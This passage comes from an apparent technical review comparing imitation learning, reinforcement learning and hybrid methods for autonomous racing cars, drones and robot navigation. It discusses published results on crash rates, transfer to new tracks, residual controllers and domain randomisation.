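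The reinforcement-learning policy shows the opposite pattern. From the start line, 3.55% of its choices in the test were fatal, yet it won every game from there when the acceleration worked. If both figures belong to the same network, the test must have included states that the policy never reaches in its own games. Gros and colleagues similarly think that both DAgger and reinforcement-learning policies avoid places where they might make a fatal choice, even if those places are on the shortest route. In the games it won, the reinforcement-learning policy took more steps than any other policy.

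### An expert that leaves no room

Gros and colleagues do not say explicitly whether the expert allowed for failed accelerations, but it almost certainly did not, so its labels are optimal for a track where accelerations never fail. Their planner looks for the route with the fewest steps. They also left the noisy settings out of the test of single decisions because an optimal action "does not make sense" there.

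The effect of this can be calculated for a car that heads straight for a wall at four cells per step and cannot turn aside. If it brakes at every step, it moves three, two, one and then zero cells, so it needs six free cells. An expert that minimizes only the number of steps will brake at the last possible moment, with exactly six cells left. If any of the four braking actions fails, the car hits the wall. All four work with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so even a perfect copy of this expert crashes in about 34% of such approaches. Braking one step earlier leaves four spare cells and cuts the crash rate to about 5%.

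In the reward used for reinforcement learning, the discount means that arriving one step later reduces the final reward by 1%, or about one point. A crash reduces the total by about 150 points, because the policy loses the final reward of 100 and incurs a penalty of 50. A policy that maximises this reward on a wet road should accept an extra step whenever it lowers the risk of a crash by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

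The F1TENTH study lacked this combination, and its cautious clones rarely crashed at the higher speed. On Racetrack, the clones copied an expert with no safety margin and crashed in half of the noisy games. So the expert's margin seems to matter more than whether the expert is optimal. This would have been simple to test on Racetrack, because the map is only 14 by 37 cells including the outer wall, small enough to compute the best policy for the wet road exactly. Cloning that policy, or letting the A* expert drive on the wet road, would have separated crashes caused by the expert's policy from those caused by the clone's mistakes.

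### Three parts of the gap

A later chapter of the thesis makes it possible to break down the lead of reinforcement learning. Gros also tested networks that had trained by reinforcement on a dry road and then drove on the wet one. From the start line, they won about 81% of games. Together with the figures in the table, this gives four steps:

1. Cloning wins 48%.
2. DAgger wins 64%. It copies the same expert but also trains on states that it reaches itself.
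3. Reinforcement learning on a dry road wins 81%. It also trains on its own states, but with a reward instead of the expert's labels.
4. Reinforcement learning on a wet road wins 99%.

Each change adds about 17 points. This breakdown is rough, because each figure comes from a single trained network and each gain might differ if the changes were made in another order. Still, it suggests that practice, the reward and exposure to the right kind of noise each contribute.

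The third step needs explaining, because on a dry road the shortest route without a crash is both the best one under the reward and the one the expert takes. The cloning loss penalises all wrong actions equally, whereas the reward penalises a crash about 150 times as heavily as a wasted step. A network trained on the reward that can't get every decision right therefore gains most from getting the dangerous ones right. The amount of experience may also have contributed. The group allowed up to 100,000 training games, while the published training curves cover 10,000. At ten moves a game, that is between 100,000 and a million moves, compared with 200,000 labels for DAgger.

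The result also depends on the crash penalty, which Gros varied from 0 to 100, with six random seeds for each value. Weaker penalties led to shorter and riskier drives, and with no penalty the policies had trouble learning to avoid crashes. When the penalty was too strong, some networks never learned to reach the goal from the start line. The best value was between 20 and 30 on the first map, but he found no value that suited a second, narrower map in all conditions.

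### The map never changes

All the policies in the table trained and raced on one map. Their inputs include the car's position on the grid, so a network can learn to turn left at a certain cell without learning anything about bends. The experiment therefore measures how the policies perform under noise and from new start states, but not on new tracks.

A reinforcement learning network trained only from the start line transferred fairly well to new start states. It won 94% of dry-road games from random positions and reached the goal even from a corner cell where it had never been stationary during training.

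Changing the task itself was harder. Gros trained a policy to reach a goal line placed anywhere on the same map. The 15 numbers could not describe this task fully, so he gave the policy an image of the map and the car's speed instead. Training took one to three million games instead of about 10,000, and the policy won 83% of its test games on a dry road. It crashed in 9% and ran out of time in the rest, often after missing the goal line by one cell. The walls stayed the same, and the experiment included no cloned policy for comparison.

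### Finding the way in unfamiliar buildings

*Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (Song, 2025) compares imitation learning with reinforcement learning on indoor navigation in new environments. It uses Habitat, a simulator in which a virtual robot moves through 3D models of buildings. The robot receives a camera view and the position of its goal relative to itself, such as 5 m north and 10 m east. It can move forward 0.25 m, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 0.2 m of the goal.

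Song trained both methods from scratch in four buildings, with 2,000 pairs of start and goal in each. The cloned policy learned from the shortest path for each pair. The PPO policy was trained on the same pairs. Its reward was the distance gained towards the goal at each step, minus a tiny time penalty, plus 2.5 for success. Both policies used the same type of recurrent network, which keeps a memory of the run so far.

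There were three tests: pairs from training, new pairs in the same four buildings, and 994 pairs in 14 new buildings. Besides the success rate, Song measured SPL, or success weighted by path length:

$$\text{SPL}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i\,\frac{l_i}{\max(p_i,l_i)},$$

where N is the number of runs, S is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, l is the length of the shortest path and p the length of the path taken. A robot that reaches a goal 10 m away by a 12 m route scores 0.83 for that run.

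On the training pairs, the clone reached about 96% on both measures and beat PPO's SPL by 13 points. On new pairs and in new buildings, PPO scored higher on both. PPO's success rate on new pairs in the known buildings was 96.75%, which would be 774 of 800 runs.

Song then gave the clone the shortest paths for another 2,000 pairs per building. This nearly closed the gap in SPL but left a significant gap in success rate. The clone's SPL was about equal to its success rate, so when it arrived, it had taken close to the shortest path, while PPO often arrived by a detour.

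A success in Habitat is a weaker result than a clean lap. A run ends only after 200 steps with a collision or 500 steps in total, so a robot that scrapes along the walls can still succeed. PPO's 96.75% success rate therefore doesn't measure how often the robot hit something, which a safety engineer would need to know first.

### Stitching, or just recovering?

Song explains PPO's lead by *stitching*, which means combining parts of different routes. Suppose a robot has practised going from the bedroom through the hall to the bathroom, and from the study through the hall to the kitchen, but never from the bedroom to the kitchen. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms, including DDPG and SAC, update the estimated return at each step using the estimate for the next step. The hall already has a high estimate for the goal "kitchen", so a step from the bedroom into the hall earns credit for that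 goal. Failed runs also help, because a robot that ends up in the wrong room has still explored part of another route. A clone trained on complete routes can't combine them this way. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) also describes how cloned policies struggle to reach a goal from states that never appeared in the same training run as that goal.

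Song did not test this hypothesis directly, and there are reasons to doubt that it is the main cause. In Song's PPO formulas, the target is the sum of the rewards that the robot actually collected, so estimates do not pass from one run to another as the hypothesis requires. However, practical versions of PPO usually do mix in such estimates, so the formulas may omit a step that the implementation included.

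More importantly, ordinary recovery from mistakes would produce the same results. A clone that has seen only shortest paths either stays on one or gets lost, which would make its SPL and success rate equal. PPO has practised on its own mistakes and can get back on course. Its reward also contains much expert knowledge, because the simulator computes the remaining walking distance from the true map of the building at every step. So in every state, including bad ones, the reward indicates whether the last move was good. When Song removed this part of the reward, PPO failed completely.

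Song did not include DAgger, which could separate the two explanations because the shortest-path planner can label any state automatically. If a DAgger policy matched PPO's success rate, recovery would be enough to explain the gap.

The two methods also learned from different amounts of experience. The clone had 8,000 demonstrations, or 16,000 with the extra data, while PPO could try each pair as often as training allowed. Song does not state how many steps PPO took, but chose it partly because Wijmans and colleagues had reached near-perfect results on this task after 2.5 billion steps. The comparison is fair for an engineer who can run simulations easily but struggles to collect demonstrations. It is less useful for deciding which method learns more from the same amount of data.

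Song expects PPO's lead in success to remain even if the clone had unlimited demonstrations, but doubling the data once isn't enough to show this. Because the start positions and headings are random, with enough demonstrations in a known building, almost any place the clone might stray to would also be the start of a shortest path in its data. Part of the gap could still persist because the clone would not have trained with a wrong turn in its memory.

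For both methods, training in four buildings instead of one improved results in new buildings but worsened them in the training buildings, especially for the cloned policy. Song suspects that a network of fixed size has trouble fitting several buildings because similar pairs of start and goal need different paths in each.

### A reward without practice

Online reinforcement learning uses a reward and practice, both of which cloning lacks. Offline reinforcement learning has the reward but not the practice. Like cloning, it trains on a fixed set of recorded runs, but it also uses the recorded rewards to work out which actions were good. If the reward alone improved transfer, offline reinforcement learning should beat cloning in new environments.

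The main difficulty with offline reinforcement learning is that nothing corrects an overestimate. If no recording contains a hard turn towards the wall, a network may wrongly give that turn a high value, and the policy cannot try the turn during training to reveal the error. Most algorithms are therefore *pessimistic*, meaning they deliberately lower the estimated value of actions that the data do not cover.

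Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, worked out when this pays off within a single environment. Let C* be the largest ratio between how often the ideal policy takes some action in some state and how often the data contain it, so C* = 1 means perfect expert data. With N recorded steps, |S| states, an effective run length H and a total reward of at most 1 per run, the shortfalls from the best policy are, up to constants, at most

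$$\text{cloning: }\ \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{|S|H\iota}{N},\qquad \text{offline RL: }\ \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H\iota}{N}}+\frac{C^*|S|H\iota}{N},$$

where ι is a logarithmic factor. Suppose H is 100 and there are enough data to make |S|Hι/N equal to 0.01. With perfect data, the bounds are 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for offline reinforcement learning. If C* rises to 1.01, the bound for cloning jumps to 0.51 and more data can't bring it below 0.5, while the other stays at 0.11. A change in start positions between recording and use is enough to raise C*, even if the expert is perfect.

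Their experiments mostly follow this pattern. In a medium-sized simulated maze, cloning trained on expert data succeeded 53% of the time, and a well-tuned offline algorithm succeeded 56% of the time. With more varied start positions in the data, the rates were 55% and 67%. Without careful tuning, the offline algorithm reached only about 20% in both cases. The differences were largest with noisy data. On three robot-arm tasks, offline reinforcement learning with recordings of a noisy expert succeeded 86 to 92% of the time, compared with 15 to 33% for cloning an equal amount of clean expert data.

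Kumar and colleagues also show that offline reinforcement learning can outperform behavioral cloning when only a few states are critical, as when a robot crosses wide rooms joined by narrow doorways. Offline reinforcement learning can use the reward to learn that many actions are good enough in the open, while a cloned policy tries to match the expert everywhere. For a car on a tight racing line, by contrast, almost every state is critical.

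Those tests all took place in the training environments. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) cites *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) as showing that popular offline algorithms do not outperform simple cloning in new environments. So a reward alone does not seem to give the advantage that PPO had in Song's new buildings.

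Weltevrede and colleagues think the problem is that the algorithm is more pessimistic in some situations than in equivalent ones. Suppose a car's recordings contain many ways of taking left bends but only one way of taking right bends. A pessimistic algorithm then lowers its value estimates for most actions in right bends, although right bends need the same steering as left bends, mirrored. They prove, for an idealised network, that even extreme pessimism does no harm if it treats equivalent situations alike, but that mild pessimism can ruin performance in new environments if it treats them differently.

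One test of the idea used a simulated two-jointed arm that has to reach the centre of a circle from different positions around it. With expert recordings from one position, an offline algorithm scored 0.49 out of about 1 across the test positions. Adding a training term that pushed the network to give the same output for rotated copies of the data raised the score to 0.98. With poor recordings, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.85. The engineer has to know the symmetry in advance to use this method. The main experiments also include no cloned policy, so they don't show that the algorithm with the extra term would outperform cloning.

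Another approach lets the policy practice in a model of the environment learned from recorded data. The agent in *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trained this way and scored higher than offline reinforcement-learning algorithms on held-out levels of seven Procgen games. For a car, such a model would have the same weakness as a hand-written simulator, because it could only be trusted near the driving in the recordings.

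An engineer who has only clean laps from a good driver and needs a policy for new tracks therefore has little reason to prefer offline reinforcement learning to cloning. The case for offline reinforcement learning is stronger if the recordings include mistakes and recoveries and someone has time to tune it.

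## Combining imitation, classical controllers and reinforcement

Offline reinforcement learning adds a reward to recorded driving, but the policy still gets no practice. An engineer with a simulator can use recordings, experts and existing controllers to make practice cheaper. There are four common ways to do this:

- Train a policy by imitation, then continue with reinforcement learning.
- Optimise a reward and an imitation score at the same time.
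- Keep a classical controller and train a policy to correct its commands.
- Train a policy that receives the simulator's full state, then have a camera-based policy imitate it.

### Practice that starts from an imitation policy

A network that starts reinforcement learning with random weights spends much of its early practice crashing at the first bend. To avoid this, the engineer first trains a network by imitation until it can get some way round the track. Its weights then become the starting point for reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the policy practises recovering from its own mistakes.

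In *A Benchmark Comparison of Imitation Learning-based Control Policies for Autonomous Racing*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues tried this on the F1TENTH car with four kinds of imitation. Their network reads a laser scan and sets steering and speed, and the expert is a pure-pursuit controller that averages 6.39 m/s. The policies trained only by imitation used 20,000 labelled examples. The combined ones started from an imitation policy trained on 3,000 examples and then practised with PPO for 20,000 steps. These are the distances the policies covered on a simulated map that none of them had trained on, and on a real car:

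| Training | New map, simulated | Real car |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 7.84 m | 6.44 m |
| DAgger | 8.90 m | 8.49 m |
| HG-DAgger | 12.34 m | 37.74 m |
| Expert intervention learning | 15.89 m | 38.04 m |
| PPO alone | 12.69 m | 5.27 m |
| Cloning, then PPO | 151.23 m (full lap) | 6.44 m |
| DAgger, then PPO | 86.49 m | 6.29 m |
| HG-DAgger, then PPO | 155.88 m (full lap) | 64.08 m (full lap) |
| Expert intervention learning, then PPO | 150.15 m (full lap) | 39.5 m |

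The cloned policy covered 7.84 m, which takes little more than a second at the expert's average speed. Further training with PPO increased that distance 19-fold. But the table gives only one distance per policy, and DAgger was a worse starting point than cloning even though it did slightly better by itself. Chance may explain much of the difference between the combined policies.

The result for PPO alone is weak evidence about PPO, because 20,000 steps is very little training. Hamilton and colleagues allowed up to 45,000 steps for a car that only had to steer, at 1 m/s. The reward function that Sun and colleagues publish also gives nothing for moving forward. It adds 0.02 for each step near the centre line and subtracts for crashes, distance from the line and steering, so a car parked on the line would receive the maximum. An imitation policy already drives at racing speed, so it may have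 supplied the forward motion that the reward does not encourage.

The real-car column measures a different kind of transfer, to a new car, floor and sensor on a familiar track. The group had scanned the real track and trained on that map in simulation. The car drove at 3 m/s, and only the policy trained with HG-DAgger and then PPO finished a lap. Cloning followed by PPO got exactly as far as cloning alone. PPO training in simulation seems to have helped on the real car only when the imitation policy already drove that car fairly well. The PPO policies also weaved more than the imitation policies, and Sun and colleagues think the difference in floor friction may be the cause.

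A policy can also lose its imitated skill during reinforcement learning. PPO relies on a second network that estimates returns, and this network starts with random weights even when the policy has been trained by imitation. Its first estimates are wrong, and large updates based on them can ruin a good policy within minutes.

Xing, Romero and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Imitation for Vision-Based Agile Flight*, address this for racing drones. They freeze the policy while the second network learns to estimate the policy's returns. Afterwards, they regularly divide the policy's current reward by the reward it earned before practice. If the ratio is above 1, they allow larger updates, up to a limit. A policy that has not yet improved therefore changes only slowly. The rule as printed never reduces the update size again, so it offers less protection against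 a collapse late in training.

### An imitation term in the objective

Once practice begins, nothing holds the policy near its expert except small updates. Another option is to keep the expert's data in the objective throughout. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, did this at Waymo, the robotaxi company, with a method called BC-SAC. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big],$$

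where D contains recorded human driving and λ sets the weight of imitation. SAC's bonus for varied actions comes on top. In situations like those in the recordings, both terms guide the policy. Elsewhere the recordings give no direct guidance and the reward decides. In practice, Lu and colleagues alternate between the two, with one imitation update for every eight reinforcement-learning updates.

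The reward covers only safety. A car less than 1 m from another vehicle is penalized by the shortfall in metres, so at 0.4 m it loses 0.6 per step. It also loses points within 1 m of the road edge, and up to 2 per step once off the road. The policy has to learn everything else from the recordings, including stopping at red lights and reaching the destination. The discount factor, γ = 0.92, also gives the policy a short horizon. If it acts at the recordings' rate of 15 steps a second, a penalty one second ahead counts for 29% of an immediate one, and a penalty three seconds ahead for about 2%.

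The recordings cover over 100,000 miles in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. A separate classifier ranks the segments by how likely an existing Waymo planner is to have a collision or near miss. The table gives the share of test segments in which the car hit something or left the road, averaged over three training runs on the hardest 10% of the data. MGAIL is an imitation method that, unlike cloning, trains in closed loop.

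| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Full test set | Progress relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC (reward only) | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest 1%, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL, the better of the two imitation methods, and 55% less often than cloning. The advantage disappears on the full test set, where MGAIL failed slightly less often, though the difference is within the spread between training runs. (BC-SAC did worse on the full set than on the hardest half because the hard subsets come from a separate collection of recordings.)

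BC-SAC also covered 12% less of the route than the human driver, while MGAIL covered 3% less. Some of BC-SAC's safety may therefore come from driving more slowly. Lu and colleagues report that a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a major loss of safety, but a large one made the policy worse.

The other road users in these tests replayed recorded movements and did not react to the policy, so if the policy braked where the human driver had not, the car behind could drive into it. Lu and colleagues sorted a sample of 40 failures for each method by cause. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and six of MGAIL's, a replayed road user hit the car because the car was no longer where the human had been. A real driver would have avoided some of these collisions, so the test may understate BC-SAC's advantage.

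Replayed traffic can also make a policy look better than it is. If a recorded driver slowed to let the human merge, the replayed car slows for the policy too, even if the policy merges in a way a real driver would not have accepted. Training on replayed traffic has the same flaw, because the policy cannot learn how others respond to it.

*PerlAD* (2026) tries to remove this limitation by gradually replacing the recorded traffic with a learned model that predicts how other road users react. Its driving policy improved notably as the share of reactive scenarios grew. But the model's predictions can be wrong, most likely in unusual situations, where recordings are scarce. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) proposes running imitation and reinforcement learning in parallel for end-to-end driving, instead of one after the other.

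### Correcting a classical controller

In residual learning, a classical controller drives and a trained policy adds a correction to each command. Ghignone, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *RLPP*, used pure pursuit for an F1TENTH car:

$$u=u_{\text{PP}}+\alpha\,u_{\text{NN}},$$

where u contains the steering angle and the speed, and α scales the network's correction. Pure pursuit assumes that the tyres do not slip, so the car runs wide if it drives too fast. The network can learn to compensate for this, and it needs less practice because the car already gets round the track.

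The group trained the network with SAC for two million simulated steps, randomly varying the tyre friction. The correction did not work on the real car at full strength, so they reduced α to 0.55, the largest value that gave ten uninterrupted laps. The average lap time fell from 14.35 s with pure pursuit alone to 13.60 s. Two classical controllers that use a tyre model were still about 7% faster. A reinforcement-learning policy without a classical controller underneath could not complete ten laps in a row, even at reduced speed.

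Ghignone and colleagues call this zero-shot transfer, and the network had no further training, but someone had to find the right α by driving the real car on the test track. The best α may be different on a new floor. An adjustable α is still a practical advantage, because this single setting moves the car continuously between the familiar classical controller and the trained one.

In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues trained the correction on the real car instead. They trained one for each of three classical controllers, and also trained a policy without a classical controller. During training, if the car crossed the track boundary or its heading strayed too far from the racing line, the classical controller took over and steered it back. The table gives average lap times on a 41 m track and the number of boundary violations before the car had completed 20 clean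 laps.

| Controller | Without correction | With trained correction |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-the-gap (steers towards the largest gap in the laser scan) | 14.37 s, 1 violation | 11.46 s, 7 violations |
| Pure pursuit | 12.13 s, 0 violations | 10.46 s, 4 violations |
| MAP (pure pursuit with a tyre model) | 10.50 s, 0 violations | 9.56 s, 2 violations in three runs |
| None, 29 minutes of training | – | 12.33 s, 0 violations |
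| None, 82 minutes of training | – | 9.97 s, 4 violations |

The corrected policies ranked in the same order as the controllers they were built on, so it helps to start with a better controller. The policy trained without an underlying controller also became fast, but it needed about three times as much training. Every corrected controller lapped faster than its uncorrected version but also left the track more often.

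Hildisch and colleagues then took the three policies trained with MAP to a 34 m track with a different layout. Without retraining, the policies crossed the boundary 1, 14 and 7 times, and the group had to stop the last two policies' runs. MAP alone never crossed the boundary. The policies' clean laps averaged 8.10 s, faster than MAP's 8.62 s. (The main text gives 8.68 s, which the appendix lists as the slowest lap.) After about 20 more minutes of training on the new track, the policies had four violations in total and averaged 7.93 s. Training from scratch on this track gave similar results.

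A controller that never ran off the new track therefore became unreliable once the correction was added. This is partly because the network can add up to 2 m/s to the speed but subtract only 0.5 m/s. If MAP takes a bend at 3 m/s and the network adds 2 m/s, the tyres have to supply nearly 2.8 times the sideways force. The network's input includes the boundaries of the next 6 m of track, so it had the information to slow down for unfamiliar bends, but it had trained on only one layout.

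The safety of a residual policy thus depends on how much the network can change the classical controller's commands. An engineer can test this before training by running the classical controller and pushing its commands to the correction limits in every direction. If the car stays on the track, a network that behaves badly within those limits is unlikely to crash it. Tighter limits make this test easier to pass but reduce how much the network can improve lap time.

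Trumpp, Hoornaert and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization*, remove the classical controller during training. The policy's average command is

$$\mu(s)=(1-\alpha)\,\mu_{\text{B}}(s)+\max(\alpha,\alpha_{\text{init}})\,f(s),$$

where μ_B is the classical controller, f the network and α_init the network's initial weight. Here α rises steadily from 0 to 1. At first the car mostly follows the classical controller. Halfway through, that controller's command counts for half, and at the end the network drives alone.

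Changing α between updates is a problem because it alters the policy without the network having learned anything. Trumpp and colleagues therefore collect driving data with the old α and raise α just before the update. PPO already compares how likely each recorded action is under the new and old policies, so the update can correct for the change. The penalty for a crash equals the reward for 50 m of progress.

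Trumpp and colleagues use a classical controller that needs the car's exact position, which a simulator provides. The final network needs only the laser scan, its own previous commands, and the car's speed and turning rate, so it can race on a track without a map. They report that it drove better than their baselines in simulation and on real cars without further training. However, the finished policy no longer has an adjustable correction. When the network of Ghignone and colleagues failed on the real car, they could turn its correction down to 0.55. With a standalone network, an engineer would have to retrain it or keep a separate controller in reserve.

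Researchers have also applied residual learning to imitation policies for road driving. *CLEAR* (2026) starts with a large pretrained model that plans a path and a speed from camera images. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a correction that shifts the path sideways at fixed distances ahead of the car and changes the target speed. A conventional controller follows the corrected plan, which slows the build-up of errors.

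Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020) gave reinforcement learning an even smaller role in *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*. They used imitation to train policies for several driving styles, such as timid and aggressive, and PPO to train a policy that chose between them every few steps. This suits situations such as turning left across traffic, where a small change in an oncoming car's speed can determine whether it is better to go or wait. A single smooth policy tends to blend the two and drive halfway into the junction. In simulation, the combined policy was safer and more efficient than any single style. But the combined policy can only do what one of its styles would do, so it cannot swerve if no demonstrator swerved.

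### A teacher with full information

Hamilton and colleagues trained their clones to copy an expert that used the car's exact position, while the clones had only laser distances. Teacher–student training applies the same idea with a teacher trained by reinforcement learning. Learning from camera images by trial and error is slow because the network has to learn to interpret the images and control the vehicle at the same time. A simulator allows these two tasks to be learned separately.

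Xing and colleagues do this for a drone that has to fly through a series of gates using only a camera:

1. They train a teacher with PPO. It receives the drone's exact position, orientation, velocity and turning rate, and the position of the next gate.
2. They train a student to imitate the teacher's commands. It receives a short history of camera images or, in a second version, the positions of the gate corners in those images.
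3. They continue training the student with PPO. The network that estimates returns still receives the drone's exact state, which is harmless because only the student flies the real drone.

The table gives the success rates of image-based policies on three simulated courses. All methods had the same budget of training samples. PIRLNav is an earlier method that clones an expert and then continues with reinforcement learning.

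| Method | Figure 8 | SplitS | Kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO from scratch | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PIRLNav | 21% | 4% | 18% |
| DAgger | 63% | 57% | 64% |
| All three stages | 85% | 76% | 82% |

Cloning failed completely because a drone is unstable and a small error quickly takes it outside the recorded flights. PIRLNav starts from such a clone, so its low scores may reflect the poor start as much as the way it continues training. On SplitS, the group also tried different divisions of the budget and found that 60% for imitation and 40% for reinforcement learning worked best.

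The last stage made the drone faster and more precise. On SplitS, the lap time fell from 8.30 s with DAgger to 7.77 s, and the average distance from the gate centre fell from 0.43 m to 0.25 m. The gates are 1.5 m wide inside, so the drone had much more room for error. In the race-car experiments, by contrast, faster policies often drove closer to the walls. The drone may have differed because DAgger's imprecision had both slowed it down and brought it closer to the gate edges, so correcting that imprecision improved both speed and clearance.

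Imitation alone also has a limit that more data cannot remove. On SplitS, the camera often has no gate corner in view, and the student then cannot copy a teacher that knows the exact position. To reduce this problem, the teacher's reward includes a bonus for pointing the camera at the next gate, which gives the student more information. Reinforcement learning also helps because it rewards the student for its results rather than its resemblance to the teacher, so the student can learn a way of flying that suits its own sensors.

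A success rate of 76 to 85% is still far too low for a drone near people. These rates are averages over six lengths of image history, so the best length would have done better. The policies also flew courses that they appear to have trained on, with start positions varied within a 1 m cube, so the results do not show how the student would do with the gates in new positions.

The teacher can also be a set of specialist policies. In *RLDG*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a separate reinforcement-learning policy for each of several robot-arm tasks, such as plugging in a USB connector, then used recordings of these policies to train a large general-purpose model by imitation. The model's success rates were up to 40 percentage points higher than when it trained on the same number of human demonstrations, and it transferred better to connectors it had not trained on. Matching these results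 would have taken six to ten times as many human demonstrations.

Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to better actions and a wider range of states in the recordings. Both could matter for vehicles too. A trained specialist drives more consistently than a person, and because it has practised, its recordings can include recoveries that a careful human driver would rarely need. But the model would also copy the specialist's driving if it left a thin safety margin, so the specialist's reward has to include clearance.

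## Training on varied tracks and conditions

Hildisch and colleagues trained residual policies on one track layout, and the policies all crossed the track boundary when the car moved to another layout. An engineer who can't retrain at every new site has to train on varied conditions, which in a simulator means changing the vehicle, the tracks and the traffic from run to run.

### Changing the vehicle

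In *domain randomisation*, the simulator draws new values ξ for its uncertain parameters, such as mass or grip, at the start of each run. The policy trains for the best average return over these draws:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi^{\xi}}\big[G(\tau)\big]\Big].$$

The engineer chooses the distribution P. For racing drones, *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies thrust, torque, drag and inertia by up to 10%, mass by up to 5%, and the delay before a command takes effect by up to 40 ms, during which a drone flying at 80 km/h covers 0.9 m. The paper also varies the start position, speed and attitude, which keeps the policy from replaying a memorised series of commands.

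It is hard to know how wide P should be. *TC-Driver* (2022), a study with the F1TENTH simulator, first found the tyre friction at which a classical model predictive controller could no longer finish a lap. It then set the standard deviation of the friction to half the distance from the mean to that limit. The friction coefficient has a mean of 1.049 and a standard deviation of 0.0375, so about 95% of the runs fall between 0.97 and 1.12. A dusty floor with a coefficient of 0.8 is more than six standard deviations below the mean.

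Training on a wider range of friction values makes the policy slower if its input doesn't reveal the value drawn. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated city cars with friction coefficients between 0.7 and 1.3 and left the coefficient out of the policy's input. In a bend with a radius of 1 m, tyres hold up to 2.6 m/s at a coefficient of 0.7, 3.1 m/s at 1.0 and 3.6 m/s at 1.3. A policy that takes this bend at 3.1 m/s slides in half of the runs. To never slide, it has to slow to 2.6 m/s, about 16% below what average grip allows.

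Memory can reduce this drawback, because the car's response to the last few commands depends on the grip. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC*, Zarrouki, Thobani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that adjusts the settings of a model predictive controller on a race car. The policy's input includes recent tracking errors, partly so that it can adapt when the car responds differently than the controller's model predicts.

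Varying training conditions even within a narrow range can decide whether a policy transfers. Sisask and colleagues multiplied every steering and acceleration command by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Without these factors, their policies steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator. Where engineers can measure how the steering and motor respond, they can also model that response, as Czechmanowski and colleagues did for their F1TENTH car.

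### Inputs that look alike on every track

A policy that receives the vehicle's position on the map, as Gros's Racetrack networks do, can memorise the map. Designers make this harder by describing the track relative to the vehicle.

Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, used this kind of input for racing drones. Their policy receives the corners of the next gate relative to the drone, and the corners of the following gate relative to the next one, so the same pair of gates gives the same numbers anywhere in the hall. It also receives the drone's attitude, speed, turning rate and last command. Papuc, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Strategizing at Speed*, give their drone three points on the track ahead, 0.75 m apart, in the drone's own frame. The race-car policy of Zarrouki and colleagues receives the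 shape and target speed of the path ahead.

Relative inputs alone do not prevent memorising. Green and colleagues also trained policies on a single track with the same inputs, and these succeeded in 0.0% of runs on unseen tracks.

### Generating tracks worth training on

The simplest track generator places gates at random. Many of the resulting tracks are impossible to fly, and others teach the policy little. Green and colleagues start from a smooth path instead:

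1. Draw random control points inside the flight volume, with a minimum horizontal distance between them.
2. Fit a closed smooth curve (a B-spline) to the points.
3. Place gates at equal distances along the curve, each turned to face along it.
4. Reject the track and start again if gates are too close together or too near the boundary.

Every accepted track has at least one smooth path through all its gates. A drone may still be unable to fly that path at speed, so the generator also limits how sharply the path may bend.

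A *curriculum* changes the difficulty of the tracks as the policy improves, because an untrained policy learns almost nothing on a hard track, where every run ends at the first gate, and a good policy learns nothing new on an easy one. *Environment as Policy* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2024) trains a second policy to set the difficulty. This second policy starts from an oval with eight gates and moves each gate by up to 1 m sideways, 0.2 m up or down, and 6 degrees in direction. After each round, Wang and colleagues rank the 100 training tracks by how many gates the drone passed. The second policy gets the highest reward for tracks between the middle of the ranking and the hardest 10%.

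Green and colleagues instead replace a track once the drone has stopped improving on it. They train on 96 tracks at once. For each track, they calculate the rank correlation ρ between the last 600 returns and their order in time, which is close to zero when the returns neither rise nor fall. At each update, they replace the track with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+1000\,\rho^2}.$$

A clear trend with ρ = 0.3 gives a probability of about 1%, and ρ = 0.03 gives about 53%.

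Training on many tracks at once also prevents forgetting. When Green and colleagues trained a policy on four tracks one after another, its success on each track fell to zero as soon as training on the next began.

### A drone on forty unseen tracks

Each policy flew 40 tracks that none of the policies had trained on, 25 times per track in simulation, from varied start positions. The policy trained on generated tracks completed 69.8% of these runs without a crash, compared with 2.4% for the method of Wang and colleagues and 0.0% for policies trained on a single track. A version that uses a camera view of the gates, with the next gate drawn brightest, completed 60.8%.

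The gap between the top two methods is surprising because Wang and colleagues had reported a 100% success rate on six unseen tracks, both in simulation and over nine laps of each track with a real drone. Their policy also flew through gates moving at 0.6 m/s. But six tracks is a small sample, and 31 of the 40 tracks that Green and colleagues used came from their own generator. Wang and colleagues had never trained their policy on tracks of that kind.

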